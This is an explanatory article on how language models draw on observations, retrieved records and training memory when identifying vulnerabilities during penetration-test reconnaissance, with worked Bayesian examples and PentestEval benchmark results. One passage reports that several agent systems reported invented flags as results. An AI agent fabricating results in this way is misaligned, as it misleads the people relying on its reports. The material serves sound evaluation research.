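# How language models use retrieved context in cybersecurity reconnaissance tasks

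## What reconnaissance is and where a model's answers come from

Reconnaissance is the stage of a penetration test in which the tester gathers information about a target before exploiting any weakness in it. A penetration test is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised. In a white-box test, the tester receives source code and design documents in advance. Reconnaissance matters most in black-box testing, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as testing in which testers know nothing of the system's internals and have only the interfaces it exposes to the outside. Real attackers also carry out reconnaissance, which *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2021) defines as a sequence of actions that gathers the information an attacker needs to exploit vulnerabilities.

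Since 2023, researchers have increasingly given this work to large language models, neural networks that learn from a great deal of text and code. A model that names the right weakness in a test target may have worked it out from what the target revealed, or it may have repeated what it learned about that product during training. Both are scored as successes, but they support very different predictions about how the model would do against a system that nobody has written about.

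### What the stage produces

Roy and colleagues sort the technical information that attackers seek into four levels: network, host, application and user. An evaluation of a model's reasoning usually needs only part of this information, namely which services a machine offers, which product, version and settings each service uses, and which functions an outsider can reach, such as a login page or an upload form. A target profile is a structured summary of these facts. The tester uses it to derive candidate weaknesses, meaning flaws or misconfigurations that someone could exploit if they are present.

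*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests the stages of a penetration test separately, divides weaknesses into standardised vulnerabilities, which public databases catalogue, and general problems, such as weak passwords, misconfiguration or badly managed privileges. These general problems are specific to one installation and have no catalogue entry.

Researchers disagree about where reconnaissance stops. *PentestEval* defines it as collecting information through the target's external interface. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) also requires the agent to operate probing tools, interpret their output and identify the vulnerability, for instance by giving its correct catalogue number. Reconnaissance scores under the two definitions therefore measure different things. The wider definition is more useful for studying whether a model infers its answers or recalls them, because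 identifying the vulnerability is the step where a model can most easily use a remembered answer instead of deriving one.

### Passive collection and active probing

A tester can gather information with or without interacting directly with the target. In ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, the US non-profit MITRE distinguishes active scanning, which sends network traffic to the target's systems, from other forms of reconnaissance, which do not. These other forms include searching public scan databases, which publish the open ports, certificates and service banners that internet-wide surveys have collected. Testers can also examine files on a public website, whose metadata may show which software and version produced them, according to MITRE's *Gather Victim Host Information*.

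The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "passive" in a different sense, to mean listening to network traffic without sending any probes, usually from a machine inside the network. Listening takes longer than active probing and misses any machine that sends no traffic. Active probing works from a distance, but it adds traffic, can set off intrusion alarms, and can be blocked by firewalls.

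Evidence from scan databases is hard to label. An entry records what the target revealed on an earlier day, but the model retrieves it like any reference document, so an evaluator could reasonably label it as either an observation of the target or reference material. The evaluator has to choose one label before the runs begin and remember that the entry may be out of date.

A probe mostly returns clues, and NIST's guide describes discovery results in general as "seldom completely accurate". A service listens on a numbered channel called a port. Port 80 conventionally carries web traffic, so a scanner that finds it open may report a web server based only on the number. A tool that starts a conversation with the service and compares the replies with known patterns provides better evidence. Many services also send a banner, a line of text that can give the product, its version and even the operating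 system. NIST rates this far above guessing from port numbers, but notes that a careful administrator can alter the banner to hide what is running.

To find vulnerabilities after a port scan, the assessor still has to compare the version numbers with a list of vulnerable versions, or run a scanner that makes the comparison. According to NIST, the scanning is highly automated but the interpretation of the results is not. People now use language models for that interpretation. Deciding what the correct answer is then raises a separate problem, which is how much confidence partial clues justify.

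### CVE records, version ranges and patches

Most lists of vulnerable versions draw on one public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. The CVE record for that ID describes the flaw and the products that have it. The record's affected version range lists the releases that contain the flaw, for example everything from 4.0 up to but not including 4.2.4. A patch is a change to installed software, and a security patch removes such a flaw.

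The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require a CVE record to identify at least one product as "affected" or "unknown", state the type of vulnerability, and include a description and a public reference. The rules recommend but do not require listing fixed versions. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE ID, so the correct record for a target may have another product's name at the top.

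The rules also exclude some classes of weakness. Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. Flaws deliberately built into software for teaching or research must not receive a CVE ID, and many test targets are software of this kind. An evaluation that accepts only CVE IDs as answers therefore cannot score a model on those flaws or on most of the misconfigurations that a human tester would report.

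Some records also now contain less detail. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records, and it used to aim to add product lists and severity scores to every one. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, but NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add details only to records that meet its priority criteria. A model that searches the database today may find an entry without NIST's product list and have to work from the original publisher's wording.

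Even a complete record describes a product, but the tester needs a conclusion about one installation of it. The tester must therefore establish applicability, which means whether the weakness's conditions (version, settings, missing patch) hold on this target. Some old flaws stay open for long periods, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) gives several reasons: the patch does not exist yet, the vendor has stopped supporting the product, or the organisation is waiting for a maintenance window. It also mentions disabling a vulnerable feature to reduce risk, so a server may run an affected version with the weak function switched off.

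### How an agent gathers and reads information

A language model alone takes in one prompt and returns one response. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes this process as a loop. The model reads the current state and selects an action, such as running a scanner or querying a database. The program carries out the action and returns the output to the model, which reasons over it and selects the next action. This may repeat many times before the model gives a final answer.

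A model's context is everything it can read at a given moment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the parts of an agent's context. The context grows with every turn of the loop, and scanner output is long, so some systems summarise the context, and some keep notes outside it and bring them back later. By the time the model answers, a banner it read early in the run may have been cut to half a sentence or removed.

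Agent builders call these notes "memory", but they are different from model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without reading it anywhere. The notes record the current task or earlier ones and reach the model only as text in its context.

Reference material enters the context through retrieval. The model, or the program around it, writes a query, and a search system ranks a collection of documents by how well they match. It compares either shared words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The best-ranked passages are then added to the context, next to the instructions and the scanner output. Some systems do this once, before the model starts, while others let the model search as needed during the task. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*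 describes this second, "just in time" approach as a noticeable trend.

Each of these steps can fail. A query that omits the version brings back records for other releases. Ranking by meaning favours documents about similar products, which are usually the wrong ones. A passage taken from a long advisory may omit the sentence that limits the flaw to a particular setting. Peng and colleagues read the logs of penetration-testing agents and found that a mismatch between retrieved content and the target was the main reason a knowledge base could make an agent perform worse.

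### Three sources of one answer

A model's answer can come from observations (anything the target reveals), retrieved documents or the model's memory. The example of an invented product shows that the answer itself reveals little about which of these sources it came from.

Suppose a file-transfer server called Tarnwick Relay has been popular for years, and CVE-1900-0417 describes a flaw in its link-preview function (the CVE Program recommends the prefix "CVE-1900-" for examples). The flaw affects versions 4.0 to 4.2.3, but only where an administrator has switched previews on. Version 4.2.4 fixes it. The test target runs 4.2.1 with previews on, so the correct answer is that CVE-1900-0417 applies.

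In one run, the model opens the login page and finds a maintenance notice that an administrator forgot to hide. The notice gives the version, shows that previews are on, and lists the update for CVE-1900-0417 as overdue. The model repeats that identifier as its answer, which comes from observation and requires hardly any reasoning.

Another run has no such notice. The banner shows version 4.2.1, and a public page displays link previews. The model searches a vulnerability database, reads a record, checks that 4.2.1 is in the affected range and that the link-preview setting matches, and answers with the identifier. It took the identifier from the retrieved record and judged that it applies by comparing the record with the banner and the page.

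If the administrator then removes the version from the banner and closes the public page, the model receives only the words "Tarnwick Relay". Its training data contained dozens of articles about this product, nearly all of them about the preview flaw, and it answers CVE-1900-0417. The answer is correct, although the model has no information about which version is running or whether previews are on.

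A grader that compares the final answer with the answer key gives all three runs full marks, because the strings are identical. Nie and colleagues make the general point that final task success does not show whether an agent used evidence faithfully. If the administrator had installed 4.2.4 the week before, the notice would have disappeared and the comparison with the record would have been negative. The model that relied on memory would have given the same answer, which would then have been wrong.

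An answer can also come from none of these three sources. Security exercises often hide a "flag", a secret string that proves the tester got in. Of the 13 open-source agent systems that Peng and colleagues tested, 8 reported an invented flag on at least one challenge. A guess among the five best-known flaws of a popular product will match the answer key quite often, while an invented flag almost never will.

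Relying on memory is not always a defect. The model that read the record correctly had to know from training what a banner is and how version ranges work. Human testers rely on such knowledge too, and their clients benefit when they recall famous vulnerabilities. An evaluator needs to isolate a more specific use of memory, in which a stored link from a product's name to a particular answer lets the model answer without using the evidence.

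Evaluators need to know whether a model's success depends on having seen the product in training. Two models might each name the right weakness on 70 of 100 well-known targets. If both are then tested on 100 equally difficult targets built on products that neither saw in training, with the same kind of documentation to search, a model that infers its answers from observations and documents should score near 70 again, while one that only recalls known products should drop to about the level of guessing. Real models will mostly fall in between, since the same model can infer on one target and recall on the next. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, also raises the score on the familiar set through recall, and detecting it takes separate tests.

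The comparison is fair only if the model can find the answer to the unfamiliar task. A CVE ID is an arbitrary label, so a model cannot infer the digits 0417 from a server's behaviour. Without the record, it can give them only from memory, from a notice like the one on the login page, or by luck. If the product is new to the model, the evaluator must either make the record available or ask the model to describe the weakness, stating which function is at fault, under which settings, and which observation supports the conclusion.

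## Defining the correct answer when the evidence is partial

The answer key for a test target has to record both what is true of the target and what the available evidence supports. The person who builds the target knows exactly what is installed on it, but the model has only a banner, a few pages and perhaps a vulnerability record, and these may fit several different installations. If the builder has applied a fix that leaves no visible trace, "not vulnerable" is true of the target, but nobody could work that out from the outside.

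### Five questions in one inference

The conclusion that a server has a particular weakness combines the answers to five questions. Separating them shows where an inference went wrong and whether the evidence was sufficient to answer that question.

| Question | Evidence that can settle it | What can leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Which product is this? | Distinctive replies, page structure or file names | Rebranded copies; a component that many products share |
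| Which version? | A version string that agrees with other behaviour; a file found in only one release | A hidden or false version string; releases that look the same from outside |
| Which configuration? | A function that is visibly on; an error message that names a setting | Settings with no outward effect |
| Which weaknesses are candidates? | Records and advisories for the product and its components | Incomplete records; misconfigurations, which have no record |
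| Which of them apply here? | The patch level, plus the settings that the weakness requires | A fix that leaves the version number unchanged |

*Reverse Fingerprinting* (2019) describes a server whose operator changed its reported version of PHP, a common web programming language, to 20.9.85. A version scanner accepted the false number, although PHP had only reached major version 7 at the time. A model that checked PHP's release history would have had good reason to reject it. A false number that matched a real release would be much harder to spot.

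A server's behavior is harder to disguise than its version string. *Automated generation of web server fingerprints* (2013) describes a method that identifies server software from its response codes to a fixed set of requests. The only labels available were the servers' own version strings, which the paper assumes are often false. The method treats the most common string for each fingerprint as correct and the others as noise. This works when the false strings vary, but would fail if most administrators of one server type had chosen the same false string.

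Observed behaviour may also fit several releases. Kondracki and Nikiforakis (2024), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested six fingerprinting tools on 1,360 releases of five popular web applications. Three of the tools use a site's static files, such as scripts and images, which change only when a new release changes them. One altered number in a script can distinguish two neighbouring releases, but if no static file changed between them, both remain equally likely. Under ideal conditions, at least one tool labelled 94.8% of the releases correctly, but many tools could not narrow a given release down to a single version. In 82 cases, a vulnerable version would have been labelled as a non-vulnerable one. On real websites, where administrators had made their own changes, accuracy fell by 20% to 80%. An evaluator who checks the answer key only against default installations will therefore overestimate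 how often outside evidence identifies the version.

Even when the software version is known for certain, it may not show whether a vulnerability applies. Operating-system distributors often backport security fixes, meaning they copy a fix into an older release without changing its base version number. West and Moore measured the effect on OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login server, in *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*. On the Ubuntu operating system, the OpenSSH banner usually includes the patch level, which most software reveals only to people with access to the machine. In a snapshot from August 2020, about 80% of the Ubuntu servers had applied the latest patch. Judged by base version alone, 80% of them would have looked more than three years out of date.

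Red Hat (2025), a large distributor of Linux software, certifies vulnerability scanners only if they avoid judging software by its version alone. It also notes that vulnerable code can be present but not exploitable, depending on how the distributor compiled and uses the software.

The five questions do not always have to be answered in order, because different products can share components. Suppose two web shop packages use the same image library, and an error message reveals the library and its patch level. The tester may not be able to tell which package is running but can still show that a flaw in the library applies. A grader that stops at the first wrong or missing answer would give no credit for that inference.

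### Reconnaissance as belief updating

Formal models of penetration testing start from the same difficulty. As *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) puts it, host configurations remain unknown until the tester scans them. The models represent the tester's knowledge as a belief, meaning a probability for each configuration that the target might have. Each observation changes these probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

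P(configuration | observation) = P(configuration) × P(observation | configuration) / P(observation)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of a configuration before the observation. The second is how often that configuration would produce what the tester saw. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), a simulator of attackers and defenders on a network, each probe works only on certain device configurations, and even there it succeeds only with some probability. A successful probe reveals some of the device's features, such as its operating system or whether a port is open, and the attacker infers the rest. A probe that returns nothing is ambiguous because the device may not support it or it may have failed by chance.

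Roy, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling*, define a configuration as an operating system and a set of installed programs. Even three operating systems and ten optional programs give 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible configurations for one machine. In a small case study, they used one recording of network traffic to learn how three operating systems behave and a second as the observations. The belief in the true system eventually approached certainty, but when systems behaved alike, reaching 90% could take many observations (15 in their example). The study covered only operating systems, and the model does not yet account for a target that deliberately misleads the observer.

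*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) models whether a program is present separately from whether it is vulnerable. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the actor cannot see the true state and has to act on probabilities. In the paper's example, a machine may have two programs, each of which is absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable. A protection mechanism that blocks attacks on both programs is either on or off, so a machine that the tester does not yet control has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible configurations. The prior is based on the machine's known state 30 days earlier and the estimated daily probability of each update. Under this prior, the protection is more than 70% likely to be on now.

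Once the tester sees that the first program is running, an attack on the second has about a 20% chance of success. If an attack on the first program fails, the chance for the second drops to about 5%, because the failure suggests that the protection is on. An evaluator who judges each weakness only on its own evidence will miss that evidence about one weakness can change the correct confidence in another.

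*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models a contest between an attacker and a defender, with a separate variable for applicability. For each vulnerability, the attacker has a probability that the defender has patched it. The paper assumes that system logs show the defender the patch status, so the defender doesn't need this probability. In an evaluation, the language model is in the attacker's position, and the person who built the target is in the defender's.

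Repeating a probe helps in some of these models but not in others. In the model by Sarraute and colleagues, the result depends only on the target's configuration, so an identical second scan adds no information. In *CyGym*, a second attempt may succeed where the first failed by chance. An evaluator has to know which case applies, since a language model that becomes more confident after loading the same page twice has usually counted one piece of evidence twice.

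Lanier and Vorobeychik consider it intractable to maintain the full set of probabilities across a whole network, so their simulated attacker acts on a limited history of its observations. Similarly, a language model agent's context contains past observations and usually no table of probabilities. For one small target, though, the evaluator can calculate the full set of probabilities and compare the model's answer with them.

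### A worked example

Pellwick Forms is an invented web application for building questionnaires. Version 2.1 runs on 30% of installations, 2.2 on 50% and 2.3 on 20%. These shares are the priors. The tester finds a preview panel on the public page. This panel appears on 10% of 2.1 installations and on 80% of 2.2 and 2.3 installations.

| Version | Prior | Chance of seeing the panel | Prior × chance | Probability after seeing it |
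|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 68% |
| 2.3 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 27% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.59, the overall chance of seeing the panel, and dividing each entry by 0.59 gives the last column. The panel is strong evidence against 2.1, but the odds between 2.2 and 2.3 stay at 5 to 2 because both show it equally often.

Suppose an advisory describes a flaw in the import function of versions 2.1 and 2.2. The flaw matters only if guests are allowed to import files, and the public page shows that they are. The probability that the target runs an affected version is 73% (5% for 2.1 plus 68% for 2.2). But 40% of 2.2 installations have a backported fix, which does not affect whether the panel appears. The other 60% are vulnerable, so the probability that this target is vulnerable is 5% + (0.6 × 68%), or about 46%.

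A model that only compares the likely version with the advisory will report a weakness that, on this evidence, is slightly more likely to be absent than present.

A version string can be included in the calculation even if it might be false. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to estimate the real configuration behind a displayed one. This requires knowing how often each real configuration produces that display. Suppose the Pellwick banner reads 2.3, and that 90% of genuine 2.3 installations show this banner while 5% of older installations show it falsely, whether or not the panel is present. The probability of version 2.3 rises to 87%, and the probability that the target is vulnerable falls to about 8%. An evaluator who assumed that banners are always genuine would put the probability of vulnerability at zero.

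The example gave the share of fixed installations as 40%, but for real software that share is hard to find. Of the 27 OpenSSH vulnerabilities that West and Moore examined, 7 never received an Ubuntu backport, so for those the share would be zero. For the vulnerabilities that did receive one, 40% to 80% of the machines that could have applied it at any given time had not done so. This is much worse than the 2020 snapshot suggests, although the data covers earlier years and measures something different. Servers at three large cloud providers were patched faster than the rest, so the right prior depends on where the target is hosted. Sarraute and colleagues call their model of software updates "reasonable, but of course still not realistic".

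### What the answer key should contain

Suppose an evaluator builds two copies of Pellwick Forms 2.2 that look identical from outside, but only one has the security fix. If the answer key allows only "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", a model that gives the same answer to the same evidence will score 50% on the pair, however well it reasons. If the key also allows "cannot be determined", a model that recognises that the evidence is insufficient can be right about both.

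Red Hat's security data offers a starting point for the other labels. It marks a product as affected by a vulnerability, fixed, or not applicable. An evaluation can add "cannot be determined" to these three and record both the truth and the supported answer for each of the five questions. For the copy of Pellwick Forms that has the fix, before the tester sees any banner, the key would look like this:

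| Question | True of the target | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Pellwick Forms | Pellwick Forms |
| Version | 2.2 | 2.2 most likely (68%), 2.3 possible (27%), 2.1 unlikely (5%) |
| Configuration | Guests may import files | Guests may import files |
| Candidate weakness | Flaw in the import function | Flaw in the import function |
| Applicability | Fixed | Cannot be determined (46% likely to be vulnerable) |

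The grader should judge the model's inference against the right-hand column. The middle column is still useful because a model that confidently answers "fixed" may have guessed, or may have obtained that fact from a source it should not have had access to.

A task needs to define when "cannot be determined" is the correct answer. Under a strict rule, an answer is determined only if every configuration that fits the observations leads to it. This rule requires no priors, but if banners can be false, almost nothing is determined. A threshold rule, such as treating an answer as determined when its probability is at least 95%, makes the answer key depend on priors that are hard to justify. A practical compromise is to state assumptions in the task, such as "treat version strings as genuine", and apply the strict rule under them. If the task requires probabilities, it should also include the base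 rates needed to calculate them.

The correct answer also depends on what the model could have observed. If a public page gives the patch level and the model never opens it, "cannot be determined" is wrong, because the model could have found out whether the vulnerability applies. The answer key should therefore list the observations available to the model. The evaluator should check that these lead to the answer in the key, for example by giving them to a colleague who does not know how the target was built.

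A model could also choose "cannot be determined" whenever a question looks difficult. To prevent this, the test set needs plenty of targets where the evidence is conclusive, including both vulnerable and non-vulnerable ones. The model should also have to name the missing fact. For Pellwick Forms, that is the version and, if it is 2.2, whether the fix is present. An answer that cites only "limited information" should not get full marks.

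### Scoring lists and probabilities

In many evaluations, the model lists a target's weaknesses and a grader compares the list with an answer key. Suppose the key contains five weaknesses that the evidence supports, and the model reports four, three of which are in the key.

Suppose a model reports four weaknesses, and three of them are among the five in the answer key. Precision is the share of reported weaknesses that are correct, here 3/4 or 75%. Recall is the share of weaknesses in the key that the model found, here 3/5 or 60%. Neither measure is enough on its own, because a model can raise its recall by reporting every possible weakness and its precision by reporting only the most likely one. Jaccard similarity divides the number of weaknesses that appear in both lists by the number of different weaknesses across the two, here 3/6 or 50%. *PentestEval* uses measures of this kind for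 separate stages of a penetration test.

Evaluators should fix the rules for unusual cases before the runs. If a target has no weaknesses and the model reports none, all three measures become zero divided by zero, even though the answer is perfect. The list of supported weaknesses should exclude any whose applicability cannot be determined. If the model reports one of these as present, that should count against precision. If it marks the weakness as undetermined, the grader should score that answer separately so that a cautious, correct answer gets credit.

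When the model gives probabilities, the evaluator can check its calibration, meaning whether those probabilities match how often its statements are true. If 46 of 100 targets that show the Pellwick evidence are vulnerable, a model that gives each target a 73% chance of being vulnerable is overconfident by 27 percentage points, while a model that gives each a 46% chance is well calibrated.

The Brier score turns this into a penalty by averaging, over all targets, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if vulnerable, 0 if not). Lower is better. On the 100 Pellwick targets, a model that assigns 46% to every target scores (46 × 0.54² + 54 × 0.46²) / 100 = 0.248. Assigning 73% scores 0.321, and assigning 100% scores 0.54.

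When the evidence about a target is balanced, a model that answers 50% every time without using the evidence scores 0.25, almost the same as a model that does the full calculation. Such targets expose overconfidence but barely distinguish careful reasoning from an uninformed guess, so the test set also needs targets where good inference leads to probabilities near 0 or 1.

If the evaluator applies the fix to all 100 targets, a model that correctly gives a probability of 46% will look badly calibrated. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing the targets at random according to the shares stated in the task. A few targets provide little evidence about calibration, so with a small sample it is better to compare the model's probability directly with the calculated one.

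### Asking for a CVE number or for the weak component

Suppose the flaw in Pellwick's import function is CVE-1900-0562. The evaluator could ask for that number, or ask which component is weak and why. The number is easy to grade against an answer key. But the model can supply it only from the CVE record or from memory, and some models may recognise a well-known test target from its CVE number alone.

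The second question covers the reasoning behind the match. A good answer would name the import function, note that guests can use it, and say that versions 2.1 and 2.2 are affected unless they have the fix. One model can explain all this but give the wrong number, perhaps because it picked a neighbouring record, while another gives the right number but justifies it by citing a flaw in the login page. A grader that checks only the number would score the second model higher.

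Even perfect evidence about the component and its version may not point to a single vulnerability identifier. The 27 vulnerabilities in West and Moore's study were all in one program and were announced over less than five years. Four of them shared a publication date, an original fix date and an Ubuntu backport date. On a server without that backport, version and patch level alone do little to distinguish the four. An answer key that lists only one would count the other three as errors. The key should accept every identifier that the evidence supports, or the question should ask for a description that distinguishes the flaws.

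Vulnerability records can also be disputed or withdrawn. Red Hat tells vendors of certified scanners to leave out CVEs it has marked as not affected, rejected or disputed, or at least to label them clearly. One of the 27 OpenSSH entries was in dispute over whether it was a vulnerability. An evaluator who uses CVE numbers should save the records when writing the answer key, so that later changes to the catalogue do not change the score.

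Descriptions of components are harder to grade because "the import function", "file handling" and "guest uploads" may refer to the same flaw or to three different ones, and two graders may disagree. Marking the component, the condition and the supporting observation separately helps. For Pellwick Forms, a model that names the import function but leaves out the possible fix would get the component right but lose marks on the condition. Asking for the CVE number separately shows whether the model can also find the right record.

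## Testing inference one stage at a time

If an answer key covers each step of an inference, an evaluator can score the steps separately. Many evaluations instead give an agent a target and record only whether it reached the final goal. Nie and colleagues found that most end-to-end penetration-testing systems begin with reconnaissance. An evaluator who sees only the final result learns little about how well a system did that step.

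Suppose one model identifies the right weakness on 90% of targets and then exploits 30% of those it identified. Another identifies it on 30% and exploits 90% of those. Both break into 27% of the targets, so they get the same pass-or-fail score.

The score can even favour the worse inference. A model that works out the right weakness from the evidence will fail if it makes a mistake in the exploit, while one that relies on a remembered answer, as in the Tarnwick Relay example, may pass. Khurana and Jain (2025) criticise outcome-only scoring for this reason in *SoK*, a review of 21 works on security agents. They add that giving credit for intermediate milestones does not solve the problem, because a brittle script can also reach a milestone.

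One remedy is ground-truth injection, which gives the model the correct result of one stage so that the next can be tested alone. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* uses it to split a test into two phases, and *PentestEval* uses it to divide a test much more finely.

### How PentestEval separates the stages

*PentestEval* divides a penetration test into six stages and tests language models on five of them. It contains 346 tasks in 12 web scenarios modelled on real security incidents. The scenarios contain 291 known weaknesses, of which 208 have a CVE ID. One weakness is a zero-day, a flaw with no public documentation.

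| Stage | What the model receives | What it must produce | Average score of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Nothing; fixed tools do this | Target profile | Not tested |
| Weakness gathering | Target profile | A search plan that leads to a list of candidate weaknesses | 0.29 (Jaccard) |
| Weakness filtering | Target profile and the experts' candidate list | The candidates whose conditions hold | 0.55 (Jaccard) |
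| Attack decision-making | Target profile, the experts' filtered list and earlier responses from the target | A priority for each weakness | 0.25 (agreement with experts) |
| Exploit generation | One weakness and a goal | A working exploit | 0.26 (share that work) |
| Exploit revision | A faulty exploit and its error message | A version that runs | 0.60 (share repaired) |

A fixed set of scanning tools builds the target profile without a language model. The profile lists open ports, detected applications and versions, pages and their contents, login points, and what each kind of user can see. Every model therefore starts with the same observations, and a wrong answer can't be the result of a scan that the model set up badly. However, this means the benchmark doesn't test whether models can obtain the observations themselves, only how they use them.

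Three experienced penetration testers produced the reference answers. They worked separately on each scenario until they had completed a successful attack. A panel of five experts then re-tested the solutions, merged them and settled conflicts by majority vote.

To check the quality of the answers, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the testers agreed before any discussion. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.86 for weakness gathering, the most open-ended stage, and 0.98 for attack priorities. The models' low scores are therefore unlikely to come from questions on which experts disagree.

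The experts' agreement does not show that their answers are complete, since all three can overlook the same flaw. A model that found such a flaw would have it counted as an error, which would lower its precision. *PentestEval* acknowledges that some attack paths may be missing, but reports that no model produced a valid strategy outside the experts' answers. The answer key may also contain weaknesses that the profile does not support, because the experts tested live targets while the models saw only the profile.

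The nine models date from January 2024 to August 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Several generations have followed, so the scores are not an estimate of what current models can do.

### Gathering candidate weaknesses

In the gathering stage, the model reads the target profile and writes a search plan. Each entry gives a platform, a query, the information sought and the reason for seeking it. A commercial search service runs the queries and follows up on the results until it finds nothing new. The grader compares the resulting list of weaknesses with the experts' list.

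The nine models averaged a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.45, so about six in ten of the weaknesses they collected were wrong, and they missed more than half of the right ones. Claude 3.7 had the highest recall, at 0.71, with a precision of 0.45. Qwen-Plus had the highest precision, at 0.58, with a recall of 0.45. Recall arguably matters more at this stage, because a later check can remove wrong candidates but cannot restore missing ones.

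Weaknesses without a CVE ID were much harder to find. On average, a model collected about 105 of them across the 12 scenarios, but only about 12 were among the 83 in the key. The benchmark paper reports an average share found of 0.17 across the scenarios that contain such weaknesses, and compares it with the overall Jaccard score of 0.29. But 0.17 is a form of recall, so the fairer comparison is with the recall of 0.45. In all three scenarios with an average Jaccard score below 0.10, weaknesses without a CVE ID outnumbered those with one.

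*PentestEval* attributes the difference to the sources. CVE records have a fixed format and sit in official databases, while other weaknesses appear in blog posts, issue trackers and forums under inconsistent names. That is plausible, but the test design probably contributes too. If an administrator has given guests too many privileges on one server, no web page describes that server, so the model has to infer the problem from the profile. An evaluator who cares about misconfigurations should therefore let the model propose candidates directly from the profile as well as through searches. The zero-day shows the limit of a search-based test most clearly, since every model missed it and no query could have found a record of it.

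Another common error was failing to search for well-documented flaws. One target ran JimuReport, a reporting application built on the Spring Boot framework. JimuReport had serious flaws with public CVE records, but most models searched only for weaknesses in Spring Boot. The four GPT models and two Qwen models made similar mistakes in three scenarios.

One possible reason is that popular frameworks appear far more often in training data than the applications built on them. *PentestEval* does not test this explanation, but an evaluator could do so by building two versions of a target that runs an invented helpdesk program, Oxlade Desk. One version would use a famous framework and the other an invented one, with equally good documentation for both. If the model searches for Oxlade Desk's own flaws only in the second version, the famous name probably distracted it in the first.

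A gathering score also depends on the search service and on what the model learned in training. A sensible query may fail because the service ranks the right page too low. A model that learned about a product's best-known flaw in training can put the CVE ID straight into the query, and the retrieved record then only confirms information the model already had. The benchmark compares results by training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, to try to measure how much this prior information helps.

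### Filtering candidates against the target profile

The filtering stage is closer to a pure test of inference. The model receives the target profile and the experts' list of candidate weaknesses, with the conditions for each. It must return the weaknesses whose conditions the target fully satisfies. Everything it needs to compare is in its context, so it does not have to recall anything about the product.

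Scores were higher for filtering, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.55. Claude 3.7 scored 0.78, Qwen-Max 0.71 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.21. DeepSeek-V3 did better than DeepSeek-R1 at gathering (0.38 against 0.14) but worse at filtering (0.41 against 0.59), a reversal that a single reconnaissance score would have hidden. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length before answering, and *PentestEval* takes the result as a sign that filtering depends more on reasoning about constraints than on broad retrieval. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and GPT-4o, which has no such training, scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 at filtering (0.65).

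About half of the filtering errors came from misread version ranges. In one case, models placed version 5.0.20 of a web framework outside a range written as 5.0.0 ≤ version ≤ 5.0.23. They got it right when the same condition was reworded to say that the weakness affects versions 5.0.0 through 5.0.23. The models could evidently compare version numbers but had trouble with the notation.

A low score may mean that the model fails on notation, which a small program that compares versions may be enough to fix, or that it cannot tell which condition matters, which is a deeper problem. An evaluator can tell these apart by writing each range in both forms and scoring the forms separately. The test should include pairs such as 3.4.9 and 3.4.10, because a model that reads the last parts as decimals will put them in the wrong order.

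The researchers also paraphrased the prompts for three models to check whether the wording affected the results, and the scores changed by an average of 0.03. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed the average score for each measure by no more than 0.03. These small changes suggest that the results don't depend much on the wording of the instructions or the temperature. However, the paraphrases didn't change the format of the evidence, which is where the version-range errors arose.

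The filtering average is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose 11 of 20 candidates apply. A model that keeps all 20 without reading the profile gets a Jaccard score of 11/20, or 0.55. *PentestEval* has no non-model baseline for this stage, but an evaluator can add one by scoring two simple strategies, keeping every candidate and keeping every candidate whose product name matches.

The instructions also tell the model to keep a weakness only if its conditions are fully satisfied, so the model must discard weaknesses that might apply along with those the evidence rules out. This stage also needs a "cannot be determined" label.

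### Ranking the weaknesses that remain

A list of applicable weaknesses does not show which one to pursue. In the decision-making stage, models and experts each gave every weakness a priority from 0 to 4. The grader then multiplied two measures of agreement:

agreement = rank correlation × Jaccard similarity of the top-priority sets

The rank correlation measures how closely the model's order for the whole list matches the experts', with 1 meaning an identical order. It can be misleading on its own. In one scenario, Qwen-Plus had a correlation of 0.976 with the experts but gave top priority to only one of the three weaknesses they had put at the top. Multiplying the correlation by this fraction gave a final score of 0.976 × 0.333, or 0.325.

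The average of 0.25 was almost the same as the 0.245 from sorting weaknesses by their standard severity ratings. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models tended to judge each weakness in isolation, overlooking that one could be useful only after another had been exploited.

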